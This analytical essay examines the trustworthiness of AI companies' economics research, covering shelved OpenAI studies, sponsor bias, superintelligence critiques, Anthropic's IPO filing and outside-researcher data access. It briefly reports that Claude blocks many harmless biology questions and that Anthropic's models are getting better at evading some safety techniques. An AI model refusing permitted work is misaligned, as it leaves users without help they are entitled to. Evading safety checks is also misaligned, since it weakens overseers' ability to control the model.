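In April 2026 the journalist Jasmine Sun reported in *The New York Times* that Lehane had killed or sidelined five research projects. *AI Politics 13*, Saunders's newsletter post about Sun's article, lists their subjects as AI's environmental impact, the gender gap in ChatGPT use, the gap between cities and the countryside, how ChatGPT steers people's career choices, and long-run economic forecasts. Sun's sources, again unnamed, said OpenAI's rule was not to release anything about a problem until it had a solution.

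Lehane spoke to Sun on the record and didn't deny that OpenAI gives some research low priority. He told her, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics." The rule that Sun's sources described also fits Kwon's message from the previous autumn, which makes both reports more credible. The reports may not be independent, though, since some of the same people could have talked to both reporters.

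Saunders calls stopping the five projects suppression, although he accepts that nobody outside OpenAI knows what they would have found. It also isn't clear how far any of them had got. Dropping a half-formed idea is ordinary management, but shelving a finished paper because of its result would be much more serious. The gender project shows how hard it is to tell the two apart. The 2025 study had already reported that the gap between men and women had shrunk or disappeared, so OpenAI had published a favourable result on gender. Managers might have stopped a later project to avoid a less favourable one, or because they thought the question had been answered.

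The long-run forecasts would matter most to anyone who wants to know where far more capable AI might take the economy. Saunders concedes that a company could reasonably call such forecasts premature, but Anthropic chose to publish its scenarios for 2030.

OpenAI still publishes research on job losses. In *The AI jobs transition framework*, a report for the company, Richmond (2026) sorted 921 occupations, covering about 148 million American jobs, by whether AI can do much of the work, whether the job still needs a person at its centre, and whether lower prices would create enough extra demand to keep people employed. About 18% of the jobs, or some 27 million, are in the group likely to come under pressure first, while Morningstar reports that 46% face less immediate change. In a foreword, Chatterji warns against both overstating disruption now and understating it in the long run.

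This is strong evidence that OpenAI is willing to discuss displacement, but it can't settle whether the company held back other findings. Lehane's public remarks suggest a motive for withholding them. In the same month, Fortune (2026) reported that he was asking people to tone down their warnings about AI. An NBC poll at the time found that 46% of American voters viewed the technology negatively and 26% positively. Lehane spoke after someone firebombed the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, so he also had reasons unrelated to research.

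In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said that they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that their safety concerns were not a reason for the dismissals, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The three dispute this, and say in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* that they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. In an open letter quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that former colleagues had become "afraid to speak".

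None of the three worked on economics, so their case is not evidence that OpenAI blocks economic findings. It is more relevant to self-censorship, because an economist who has seen colleagues lose their jobs after contact with outsiders may hesitate to show a draft to a professor. Clear rules, even strict ones, would reduce that fear because staff would know what they could share.

### Brundage and Gebru

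Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years, most recently as its senior adviser on readiness for AGI. News reports often quote his remark that it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. He gives a fuller account in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He thought it reasonable for companies to place some restrictions on publication, and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication policy, but felt the limits had "become too much". He also lacked time for research he considered important.

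Brundage's other main reason was bias. He had tried to be impartial, but he was sure that working with people at OpenAI every day had affected his judgement. He added that outsiders were right to question policy ideas from people with a financial interest, and that they often dismissed a company's warnings about fast progress as hype. An accurate warning may therefore do less good coming from an employee than from an outsider.

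His team broke up when he left, and its economists moved under Chatterji. Fortune (2024) noted that he wasn't the first person at OpenAI to have trouble over a publication. In 2023 Altman criticised Helen Toner, then a member of the board that oversaw him, for co-writing a paper on AI safety that implicitly criticised the company.

Google had a more open conflict in December 2020. Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, had written a paper with colleagues inside and outside the company about the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the prejudices they pick up from training text. Google asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She set out conditions for staying, and Google replied that it accepted her resignation. Gebru said Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and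 that she and her colleagues had left too little time for internal review.

The paper was published in 2021, so anyone can read what Google objected to. Neither side disputes that Google asked for the paper to be withdrawn or its employees' names to be removed. They disagree about why, and outsiders can't easily judge. Journals and universities also reject papers for ignoring relevant work, but a company with a commercial objection could give the same reason. Removing the names would have allowed the argument to be published without showing that Google's own researchers agreed with it.

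### How selective release misleads

Suppose a company's economists finish 20 sound studies of its product, ten favourable and ten not. The company publishes all ten favourable studies and four of the others. Readers then see 14 studies, of which 71% are favourable, compared with 50% of all those completed. A reader who checked every published study would find nothing wrong with any of them.

The average result changes too. If output per worker rises by 6% on average in the favourable studies and falls by 2% in the others, the average across all 20 is a rise of 2%. Across the 14 published studies, it is a rise of (10 × 6 − 4 × 2)/14, or 3.7%, nearly twice as much.

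Readers could correct for this if they knew what share of its unfavourable studies the company publishes. If the share were 40%, four published studies would imply ten in all. But only the company knows the share, and it can still cite those four studies and truthfully say that it publishes unwelcome results.

The choice of questions can further bias what gets published. Suppose the economists had first considered 30 studies and dropped ten that seemed likely to turn out badly. If they guessed right, only a third of the 30 would have been favourable, yet 71% of the published studies still are. Even a complete list of the finished studies would be 50% favourable.

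### What drug trials show

Researchers have measured this kind of tilt, known as sponsor bias, most thoroughly in medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The review was written for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence.

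They reported risk ratios, which divide how often something happens in company-sponsored studies by how often it happens in other studies. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The range shows the values that fit the data reasonably well.

| Outcome in company-sponsored studies | Risk ratio | 95% range | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable result on whether the treatment works | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
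| Favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable result on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusion agrees with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies did. With the same baseline of 50 for favourable conclusions, about 67 of every 100 sponsored studies would reach one. The result on harms is inconclusive because its range runs from well below 1 to almost 3. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for whether treatments work and low for conclusions.

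Sponsored studies did no worse on the standard checks of method, and did better on blinding (keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). A reader who trusts a study because its methods are sound would therefore miss the bias.

Part of the difference might be innocent, because companies have good reason to pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work. But that can't easily explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often, so something else must have happened between the data and the final text.

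Sismondo (2021) argues in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* that drug companies tilt published research in their favour mostly by running it themselves. Between 70% and 75% of the industry's spending on trials goes to contractors that work for the companies. A company can compare its drug with a weak rival or choose a dose that favours its product. Often its own statisticians analyse the data and a ghostwriter drafts the article that professors later sign. Companies have also published antidepressant trials with good results much more often than those with bad ones. Researchers discovered this by comparing medical journals with the files of drug regulators, which had received all the trials.

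Selective release alone could produce a difference as large as the one Lundh and colleagues found. In the example of 20 studies, publishing all ten favourable studies and about six of the ten unfavourable ones would raise the favourable share from 50% to roughly 63%, an increase close to their ratio of 1.27.

More recent work shows a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined 600 influential trials. Of the 409 with company funding, 89% favoured the sponsor's product. The share was 92% when companies paid for everything and 80% when they shared the cost. These figures overstate the problem, because the sample contained only the most cited trials and doctors tend to cite successful ones. The findings on openness depend less on how the trials were selected. Of the 303 trials that companies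 funded alone, 92% published their full plans, compared with 72% of the rest, but only one had made its data available.

In nutrition, *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* compared reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 without industry sponsors. With so few reviews, the true ratio between these two rates could be anywhere from about 2 to more than 100.

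### Do these findings apply to AI companies?

The evidence from medicine is more useful for understanding how the bias works than for predicting its size at an AI company. Anthropic and OpenAI have even more control over their internal studies than a typical drug company has over a trial, because they also create the product's usage records and decide who sees them. Standard checks of a study's methods would probably miss selective release here too. No regulator receives every study that AI companies complete, so nobody can look for unpublished ones as researchers did with antidepressants.

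A drug company can sell more if a trial succeeds, but few customers choose an AI system because of an economics paper. It is also often unclear which result would help the AI company. A finding that Claude can do most of an analyst's work might attract employers and investors but alarm voters. Bias in AI economics might therefore raise estimates of job losses in one paper and lower them in another, depending on the audience.

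Medicine also has thousands of trials that test nearly the same question under different sponsors. AI economics has a handful of large studies that differ in almost every respect, so nobody can yet calculate a risk ratio for the field. The figure of 1.27 is a reason to be suspicious of results from AI companies, but it would be a mistake to reduce every one of them by 27%.

### Why research inside companies is still worth having

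Outsiders can't do some of this work, such as Anthropic's study of its own workforce, and they learn about new uses of AI later than the companies do. Brundage expected to lose access to some information about the most advanced systems when he left, though he thought enough was public to show policymakers that the matter was urgent.

Employees can also change what a company does. Brundage credits his teams with starting OpenAI's programme of outside red teaming, in which independent testers try to make a model misbehave, and with driving its first system cards, the public reports on a model's risks. An academic could have recommended both, but would have had to persuade someone at the company to adopt them.

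Companies do publish unwelcome results. In a January 2026 study that Saunders describes, Anthropic reported that some people let Claude make personal decisions for them and later regretted it. "You made me do stupid things," one user told it. In an Anthropic experiment with junior engineers, those who used Claude Code did not finish their tasks much faster and understood the work less well when tested afterwards. The experiment is the better evidence of independence, because an employer who read it might decide not to buy Claude Code for trainees.

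Saunders doesn't think this makes Anthropic fully open. Publishing bad news is part of its brand, and he notes that an internal survey of its employees became public only through a leak. OpenAI also publishes unflattering figures. Forlini found a graph in its August report that showed business use of its products almost flat in the last quarter of 2025, and the weak link with revenue was in a small table on page 35. OpenAI published both results without drawing attention to them, and a journalist was able to find them.

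Another criticism is that some of this research reveals little. Anthropic reported that people get better at using Claude with practice, a finding that *The Economist* considered obvious, according to Exame. A company may produce many such results because it avoids difficult subjects, or because it has only begun to study a new technology.

### Academics with company ties

A professor who works with an AI company keeps a university job and can publish on other subjects without the company's permission. The professor faces pressures similar to an employee's, but milder.

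OpenAI's August report has five authors. Its first page lists two of them, David Holtz and Prasanna Tambe, as professors at Columbia and at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. According to a footnote, both worked on the report as paid contractors for OpenAI. The company disclosed the payment, which is better than the ghostwriting Sismondo describes, but a reader who skips the footnote will think the study is partly independent. OpenAI also lists Tambe as its Economist in Residence.

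Access to data can influence academics who take no money. Deming, for example, needed OpenAI's records for the ChatGPT study. A professor who needs the same records for future papers has a reason to word criticism gently, even if nobody at the company asks for that.

A company can also choose which outsiders to help. OpenAI says its Economic Research Exchange aims to produce "credible, independent evidence". But the company selects the researchers, who work in structured collaborations with its economists, and it asks applicants to explain how OpenAI's tools would help answer their questions. A study of how ChatGPT affects accountants would suit the programme well, unlike a history of OpenAI's lobbying. Even if every accepted project were honest, the projects together would still mostly cover subjects that OpenAI is willing to support.

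Younger researchers may feel the pressure most. OpenAI's visiting researchers include doctoral students from MIT, Berkeley and Harvard, who need results for their theses and will soon need jobs. Exame reports that fairly junior jobs at AI companies can pay $300,000 a year or more, and that total pay for senior researchers can reach $925,000. A student who hopes for such a job has a reason not to annoy a possible employer, even before receiving any money from it.

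Daron Acemoglu has said he hopes AI companies aren't hiring economists merely to promote their own views or add to the hype. Alex Imas, now at Google DeepMind, has so far done neither in his best-known work on the subject, a running summary of productivity research. It reports encouraging gains in small studies but little sign of large effects on the whole economy.

Some academics think their colleagues have too little contact with AI companies. A prominent economist told *The Economist* of being shocked at how few had even tried to talk to Anthropic or OpenAI. Academics who keep their distance avoid the pressures of a grant or contract, but for most questions about how people use AI, they have to rely on the data the companies decide to release.

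## Does research on superintelligence serve the companies that build AI?

A company can benefit from research on a subject without altering any of the papers. Some critics think this is true of superintelligence, because the more seriously people take it, the more important the companies building it look, whatever each study concludes.

### The critics' argument

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in English and digital humanities at University College Cork, made this case in Noema in December 2025. He starts with the forecast that human-level AI will arrive in five to twenty years, which people have been making in some form since the mid-twentieth century. That is soon enough to justify huge investment now, he argues, but too far off for anyone to have to answer for the forecast yet. Investors put in money because human-level AI seems close, young researchers go where the funding is, and governments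 hold back rules that might hinder their own companies. Other kinds of AI get less funding. If very powerful AI does arrive, part of the reason will be that the forecast drew resources towards it, and the public will have had little say.

O'Sullivan also thinks this talk harms people AI affects today. He describes Amazon warehouse workers whose handheld devices set their routes and monitor their toilet breaks, and content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, who view violent and abusive material so AI systems can learn to filter it. Legislators and unions could improve both jobs with ordinary rules. But a demand to inspect the warehouse software looks petty beside human extinction, and pointless if the job is about to disappear.

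Warnings of catastrophe also raise the standing of the people who give them. If AI might destroy humanity, the public needs experts who understand it, and many of those experts work for the companies building it. Each company can then justify going faster by pointing to a less careful rival. In O'Sullivan's view, events at OpenAI in November 2023 showed who really held power. The board dismissed Sam Altman over doubts about his candour, employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested billions, offered to hire them. Altman soon returned, and board members who had opposed him resigned.

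Donovan (2025), in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, adds that it isn't clear how anyone would measure a superintelligence. He also argues that a failed forecast would still do damage, because by then governments would have moved money from education and climate monitoring into dirty power grids.

In July 2026, companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published a letter calling for wider use of AI models that anyone can download and modify. Four days later, employees of leading AI companies released *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to slow the most advanced AI work. More than 1,300 people signed it. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* argues that the two letters are less opposed than they look, because neither would change who owns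 AI. A government-backed slowdown could even make a few companies indispensable to whoever writes the rules.

The point about ownership is strong. It fits the Anthropic Institute's research agenda, which covers how to slow AI down but not who should own AI companies. The point about distraction is less well supported. O'Sullivan cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which mentioned civil rights and labour but placed its strictest requirements on developers of very large models. Those are the companies that, he says, talk about catastrophe partly to escape regulation. He also gives no figures showing that present harms would get more money or attention if people worried less about future ones.

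### Is superintelligence already here?

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, objects to the concept itself. In a talk covered by Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he argued that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, since corporations, democracies and religions can all do things that no individual can. He sees AI as another way to extend what people do together. In his view, if engineers separate an AI system from people, it becomes dangerous because it lacks the feedback that would keep it stable, and less useful because it has no place in how people produce things.

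One of his examples is kaizen, a system that Japanese manufacturers adopted after the Second World War. The manufacturers gave factory workers carefully chosen information about the whole production process, and the workers used it to improve their own steps. No worker had to understand everything about making a car. An engineer who thinks of intelligence this way might build AI that tells workers what they need to know, while one who pictures a separate artificial mind might try to replace the workers.

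Unlike O'Sullivan, Weyl objects that the usual idea of superintelligence leads engineers to build the wrong systems, whoever profits from it. But his definition counts both corporations and AI systems as superintelligent, and so leaves out a difference that matters for wages and political power. Workers can stop a corporation by striking, but a strike can't stop an AI system that does the same work alone. His definition doesn't make that system less of a problem, so his argument works better as advice on design than as a reply to the forecasts.

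### Three claims that critics often join

People who call superintelligence an industry story may mean that the forecast is false, that it is useful to AI companies, or that researchers study superintelligence because doing so is useful to those companies. Any one of these could be true without the others. For example, a company that sells flood insurance gains from flood forecasts even when they are accurate and the forecaster has never heard of the company.

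Whether the forecast is false depends on what AI can do and what effects that has. Who employs a forecaster can be a reason to check the forecast, but it doesn't prove the forecast false. Many past predictions have failed, which is good evidence against trusting anyone's predicted date, but weaker evidence that the event will never happen.

Some of the critics' descriptions of AI have also quickly become outdated. Donovan called language models "bad at math" in December 2025, and within a year thousands of OpenAI's agents had together solved a famous mathematics problem. Anthropic's *Policy* reports that one of the company's 2026 models found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also tells investors that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research.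 Much of this evidence comes from the companies, and none of these systems is a superintelligence. Still, it is no longer fair to call the subject pure speculation about machines unlike any that exist.

The same evidence gives little support to the social forecasts, so someone could accept everything the companies report about their models and still doubt that the labour share will collapse. A system can solve a mathematics problem without changing anyone's wages, and the American payroll records through June 2026 show no widespread job loss. Nobody can yet observe whether governments neglect citizens whose work they don't need.

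The idea of superintelligence is older than the companies, which complicates the claim about researchers' motives. O'Sullivan himself traces it to the mathematician John von Neumann, whose remarks a colleague recalled in 1958, and to Irving John Good in the 1960s. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, the year before OpenAI's founding. Scholars with no stake in the industry have reached similar worries, including Pueyo, the ecologist who feared that superintelligence would emerge under neoliberal policy.

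O'Sullivan replies that research can be independent of the companies and still depend on other funders. Philanthropists in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good through careful calculation, paid for much of the research on AI risk, and the movement encouraged its members to take jobs in government and at AI companies. He thinks the idea spread more because of this funding and access than because experts agreed.

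Research on superintelligence could serve AI companies even if every researcher is sincere. Suppose 50 people study superintelligence and 50 study surveillance in warehouses, all out of honest interest. AI companies then hire 20 of the first group and two of the second, and give them data and publicity. Everyone still writes what they believe, but the public hears far more about superintelligence. To find out whether this has happened, someone would have to compare what researchers worked on before and after the companies' funding began, and check which proposals the companies turned down. According to one report, however, OpenAI sidelined its own long-run economic forecasts, so at least one company may have seen such work as a liability.

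A company's willingness to lose money is also evidence about its motives. In an exchange reproduced on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, Dario Amodei lists decisions that he says cost Anthropic business. Anthropic had a powerful new class of models in February 2026 but offered them only to selected partners until June, while it built stronger protections against cyberattacks. It also blocks so many harmless biology questions that biologists joke about it and competitors use it as a selling point. Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, who had listed other decisions, including that Anthropic spends heavily on speeding up AI research and that it withdrew a promise to slow down unilaterally if it couldn't show that the risks were under control.

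Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's examples were costly, though he thinks the company had little choice in several of them. The examples make it hard to believe that Anthropic's concern is only for show. But Amodei defends both lists with the same theory, that a careful company has to stay at the frontier to influence the others. This puts the company very close to the role of reluctant guardian that O'Sullivan describes. The theory justifies almost any commercial success, even if the company sincerely believes it.

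### What the companies gain and lose

The best recent evidence on whether the research is useful to companies that build AI is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its plan to sell shares, filed on 26 October. The sale could raise about $100 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

Forecasts of vast effects clearly help to sell the shares. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* notes that Anthropic cites an estimate of $22.5 trillion for AI's total economic impact through 2031, and calls it probably too low. World output last year was $118 trillion. Mowshowitz, in a second post on thezvi, concludes that self-improving AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. David Hsu of the Wharton School observes in CBS News' *Anthropic's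 IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company wants investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

Anthropic also uses its economic research in its IPO filing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic expects that AI may bring economic disruption like that of earlier technologies "but greater in magnitude". Anthropic then cites its Economic Index and macroeconomic models as signs of its commitment to studying the problem. This is direct evidence that the research is useful to the company, but not that the economists wrote it for that purpose.

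The wording is also stronger than the research behind it. In work published a month earlier, Korinek and colleagues didn't rule out their modest scenario, which would be a small disruption by historical standards.

The same filing shows how such forecasts can hurt the company that makes them. Anthropic lists special taxes on AI among the risks to its business. As Chakravorti (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, it also warns that its statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation". Its public positions on safety and regulation could also bring investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and visa problems for its staff, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting. One investment analyst, quoted in the Los Angeles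 Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), thought the disclosures in a leaked draft gave small investors every reason to hesitate.

A long list of risks is weak evidence of what a company believes. Shareholders can sue over a danger that a company knew about and hid, so lawyers have reason to include everything. Even so, Anthropic's list is long, filling 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). Nolan calls it perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures from any company going public, while Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays the danger down to look like a normal business. If Mowshowitz is right, the company doesn't think investors want to hear about extinction.

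Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, finds better support for the critics in what the prospectus leaves out. In the risk section, Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills. A register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with Oxfam includes both, as well as harm to people such as Kenyan content moderators. But a prospectus is meant to tell investors what they could lose, so the omission reflects that purpose at least as much as the company's priorities.

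Forecasts of job losses are even harder to classify. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Warns That AI Will 'Likely' Replace Jobs* reports Amodei's prediction from May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and push unemployment as high as 20%. He and Jack Clark repeated the warning that September, when Anthropic raised $13 billion, and Clark added that governments would need "some kind of policy response". Such a forecast may attract employers who want to cut their wage bill, but it may also give legislators a reason to tax the company that makes it.

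Suppose investors value a company at $1 trillion before any special tax on AI, and see a 10% chance of a tax that would take a quarter of its value. The company's expected value after tax is then $975 billion. If a dramatic forecast raises the value before tax to $1.1 trillion but also makes the tax more likely, the company benefits only if the chance of the tax stays below about 45%. So the same forecast could help the company while Congress opposes regulation, but hurt it if an election makes the tax much more likely.

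Amodei denies that he exaggerates. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he responds to the charge of "safety theater" by saying that people can already verify some of the company's claims, while others depend on the future. Anthropic's economists are more restrained. Even in their extreme scenario, unemployment is 11.9% at the start of 2030, well below his upper figure. Anthropic published that scenario, which counts against the idea that its researchers' job is to supply numbers for his speeches.

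### Company policies and company research

If the research only served the companies, we would expect them to follow its findings when doing so requires little sacrifice and ignore them when it requires a lot. Anthropic has published enough of its research and policies for a rough comparison.

| What Anthropic proposes or has done | Related research | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Measure AI's effects on work, modernise support for workers, and do more if disruption is worse | Its 2030 scenarios range from hardly any extra unemployment to 11.9% | Closely |
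| Tests, outside evaluators and incident reports for the most capable models | It reports that its models are getting better at evading some safety techniques | Closely |
| Give 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | In the extreme scenario, capital owners receive almost all the gain | In direction, but not in size |
| A draft federal law that would override much state law | Its scenarios don't address the question | No clear support |
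| List AI taxes as a business risk | Korinek's academic work foresees a tax on autonomous AI systems | Possible conflict |

The first two proposals would cost Anthropic something, but governments would pay for most of the support for workers. Anthropic is also putting $350 million into policy trials, partnerships and outside research. It accepts that the industry shouldn't govern itself, but Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik thinks the kind of regulation the big AI companies have proposed would amount to self-regulation.

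The stock fund comes closest to addressing the researchers' concern with ownership. At a valuation of $2 trillion, the highest estimate before the sale, 5% would be worth $100 billion, or about $300 for each American if the fund shared it out. Compensating cognitive workers in the extreme scenario would take about 9% of GDP, which is more than $2.5 trillion every year even in an economy of today's size. One company can't be expected to cover that. The fund's shares also carry no votes, as Mowshowitz notes on thezvi, so the gift transfers some wealth but no control. Truthout's complaint that corporate power stays intact applies almost exactly to the fund.

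The draft federal bill is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's record. The company had supported AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Then the draft, which it had shared with Congress, leaked. Calvin thinks the bill would override significant parts of state law and make it very difficult for the federal government to block a new model. Mowshowitz, on thezvi, considers it stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and doubts that it would be clearly better than no law at all. Amodei concedes that the company could have handled the matter better.

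The case for national safety rules is reasonable, because a model that can help design a biological weapon is equally dangerous in every state and developers can't easily build 50 versions of it. Anthropic's scenarios for jobs vary widely, which suggests more caution about national rules on employment, and the company calls for much more research on policy. States that try different kinds of retraining or wage insurance would provide some of that research. Whether the bill conflicts with Anthropic's research therefore depends on whether it would restrict those experiments as well as state safety rules.

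Taxes may be the clearest test of whether this research serves the companies. Before he joined Anthropic, Korinek worked out with Lee Lockwood how governments might eventually tax autonomous AI systems. Anthropic now tells investors that such taxes could hurt its business, though a company can disclose a risk without opposing the policy. But if Anthropic published a study estimating the best tax rate on its own products, it would be hard to explain that study as a service to shareholders.

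## What arrangements would let outsiders check company research?

Outsiders can check a drug trial by running another one, but they usually can't repeat a study of ChatGPT or Claude conversations, because only the company has the conversations. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* makes the same complaint about social networks, and points out that academics studying other industries can often generate their own data.

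AI companies have begun to give some outsiders access. How much those outsiders can check depends on who chooses the question, who controls the data and who decides what gets published.

### Claude data for outside researchers

In spring 2026, Anthropic let outside researchers from a Stanford lab, an Oxford lab and METR study how people use Claude. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes the pilot as probably the first of its kind at an AI company. Each group chose its own questions and studied about 250,000 conversations. As with the Economic Index, Claude read the conversations and answered the questions, and the researchers received only the categories and the number of conversations in each.

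Under the contracts, Anthropic could review the work only for user privacy, confidential information, accuracy, and details that would help people break its rules. The groups could otherwise publish what they liked. The Stanford team found that in more than half of the conversations, people handed over consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves.

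Anthropic kept more control over the data. Its staff checked every category before sharing it, and edited or removed those that described how users got round its safeguards. According to its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), these changes affected between 3% and 4.3% of conversations in each study. Staff also withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because they suspected its wording had produced misleading categories. They may well have been right, but the Oxford team could not check because it did not have the conversations.

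The choice of data matters more than these deletions. Anthropic left out all Team, Enterprise and API customers, so the researchers couldn't study the business use in which automation is most common. It also chose groups it already knew and trusted. It had tested the tool's accuracy only on conversation topics, not on users' feelings or Claude's behaviour, which the Oxford team is studying.

Privacy was a smaller obstacle than companies sometimes suggest. Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. Anthropic then published the results, so anyone can check how the three groups interpreted the categories, but not whether Claude sorted the conversations correctly. The pilot was slow and expensive, and Anthropic hasn't decided whether it can expand it.

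### Grants for outside economists

Anthropic also runs the Economic Futures program, which has offered economists $10,000 to $50,000 each, plus $5,000 in Claude credits, for studies they can finish within six months. It planned symposia for 2025 with Georgetown University and the London School of Economics, where selected applicants would present policy proposals. Anthropic suggests research questions but accepts applicants' own. Some of its questions assume an answer, such as how to speed up "beneficial adoption", while others could be awkward for the company, such as how taxes should change as AI makes capital more productive relative to labour.

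Anthropic's published grant terms don't include a review of papers before release. Grant holders get advice on the Economic Index, which is already public, so the company also has little data to withhold from them. They are more independent than the researchers in the Claude pilot but have access to less data.

OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange gives researchers more data but under stricter terms. In its call for proposals, OpenAI (2026) offers $25,000 per project plus $7,500 a month for an assistant, which comes to $70,000 for a six-month study. It lists 14 projects in the first group, led by academics at universities including Chicago, Berkeley and Yale. Its suggested questions include whether AI makes markets more concentrated and firms more dependent on their suppliers. Honest answers to these could embarrass OpenAI, but the company prefers proposals that fit its own priorities.

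Researchers on the Exchange design and analyse their own studies. They receive approved usage data under a non-disclosure agreement, share interim findings with OpenAI's economists, and publish through an agreed process in which OpenAI reviews papers for accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The "appropriate context" criterion could cover almost any disagreement. For example, if a study found that firms using ChatGPT hired 8% fewer junior staff, OpenAI might ask the researcher to open by saying that total employment rose. That could help readers understand the result or make it easy to miss. The published terms are preliminary, and individual contracts may define the review more narrowly.

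### The Meta election studies

In the closest precedent, Meta worked with 17 academics in 2020 to study how its platforms, Facebook and Instagram, affected that year's American presidential election. Natalie Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University assembled the academic team. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts*, the academics insisted from the start that they would publish whatever they found.

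The outside researchers in Meta's 2020 US election research partnership took no money from Meta, though it paid for the research. They had the final word on design, analysis and wording, registered their plans in advance, and hired their own press team. An independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, watched more than 500 hours of meetings. He described what he saw in an interview for *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023).

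The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023, and most reported experiments. In one, some users saw posts in chronological order instead of the order chosen by Facebook's algorithm. In another, users stopped seeing reshared posts, and in a third they saw fewer posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes measurably reduced polarisation. Removing reshared posts made people less informed about politics, as Wagner notes in a passage quoted in Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023).

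Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented the results as further evidence that key features of Meta's platforms don't by themselves cause harmful polarisation. Wagner thought this went beyond what the papers showed. Columbia Journalism Review reports that some of the academics and officials at *Science* objected too. An experiment that changes a few thousand people's feeds for three months can't show what would happen if everyone's feed changed, or how Facebook had affected politics over the previous decade. Meta also made emergency changes to its ordinary feed around the election to limit misinformation, so for part of the experiment the academics were comparing the chronological feed with an algorithm that was stricter than usual.

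Wagner concluded in *Science* that the work was trustworthy but shouldn't be a model for later partnerships, because the academics had only "independence by permission". They never held the raw data, and sometimes had to watch Meta's researchers run an analysis on a shared screen. Meta wouldn't let them invent and test new features that might have reduced polarisation. Its staff also recommended finishing the experiments first, and had privately expected these to show the smallest effects. Wagner accepts that the experiments were also the quickest to analyse, which was an innocent reason to finish them first.

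Meta refused one team's request for data on who followed whom. After *Science* had accepted the paper, an academic mentioned that this data would have been useful. A Meta researcher replied that they could have done it, and that another team was already using a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former Meta employees had told him that the company's researchers would answer questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

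Outsiders face this problem at an AI company too, because they can't request records they don't know exist. A right to publish doesn't help them find out about those records.

In *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* (Munger, 2025), the political scientist Kevin Munger raises a different objection, that platforms change too quickly for anyone to repeat such studies. He argues that regulators should make companies measure and disclose their own effects. The Meta project took more than three years to produce its first papers. A study of ChatGPT that began at the product's launch and followed the same timetable would have come out in early 2026 and described models that OpenAI had long since replaced. But his proposal would leave the measuring to the companies, so it would need auditors with access to the underlying data.

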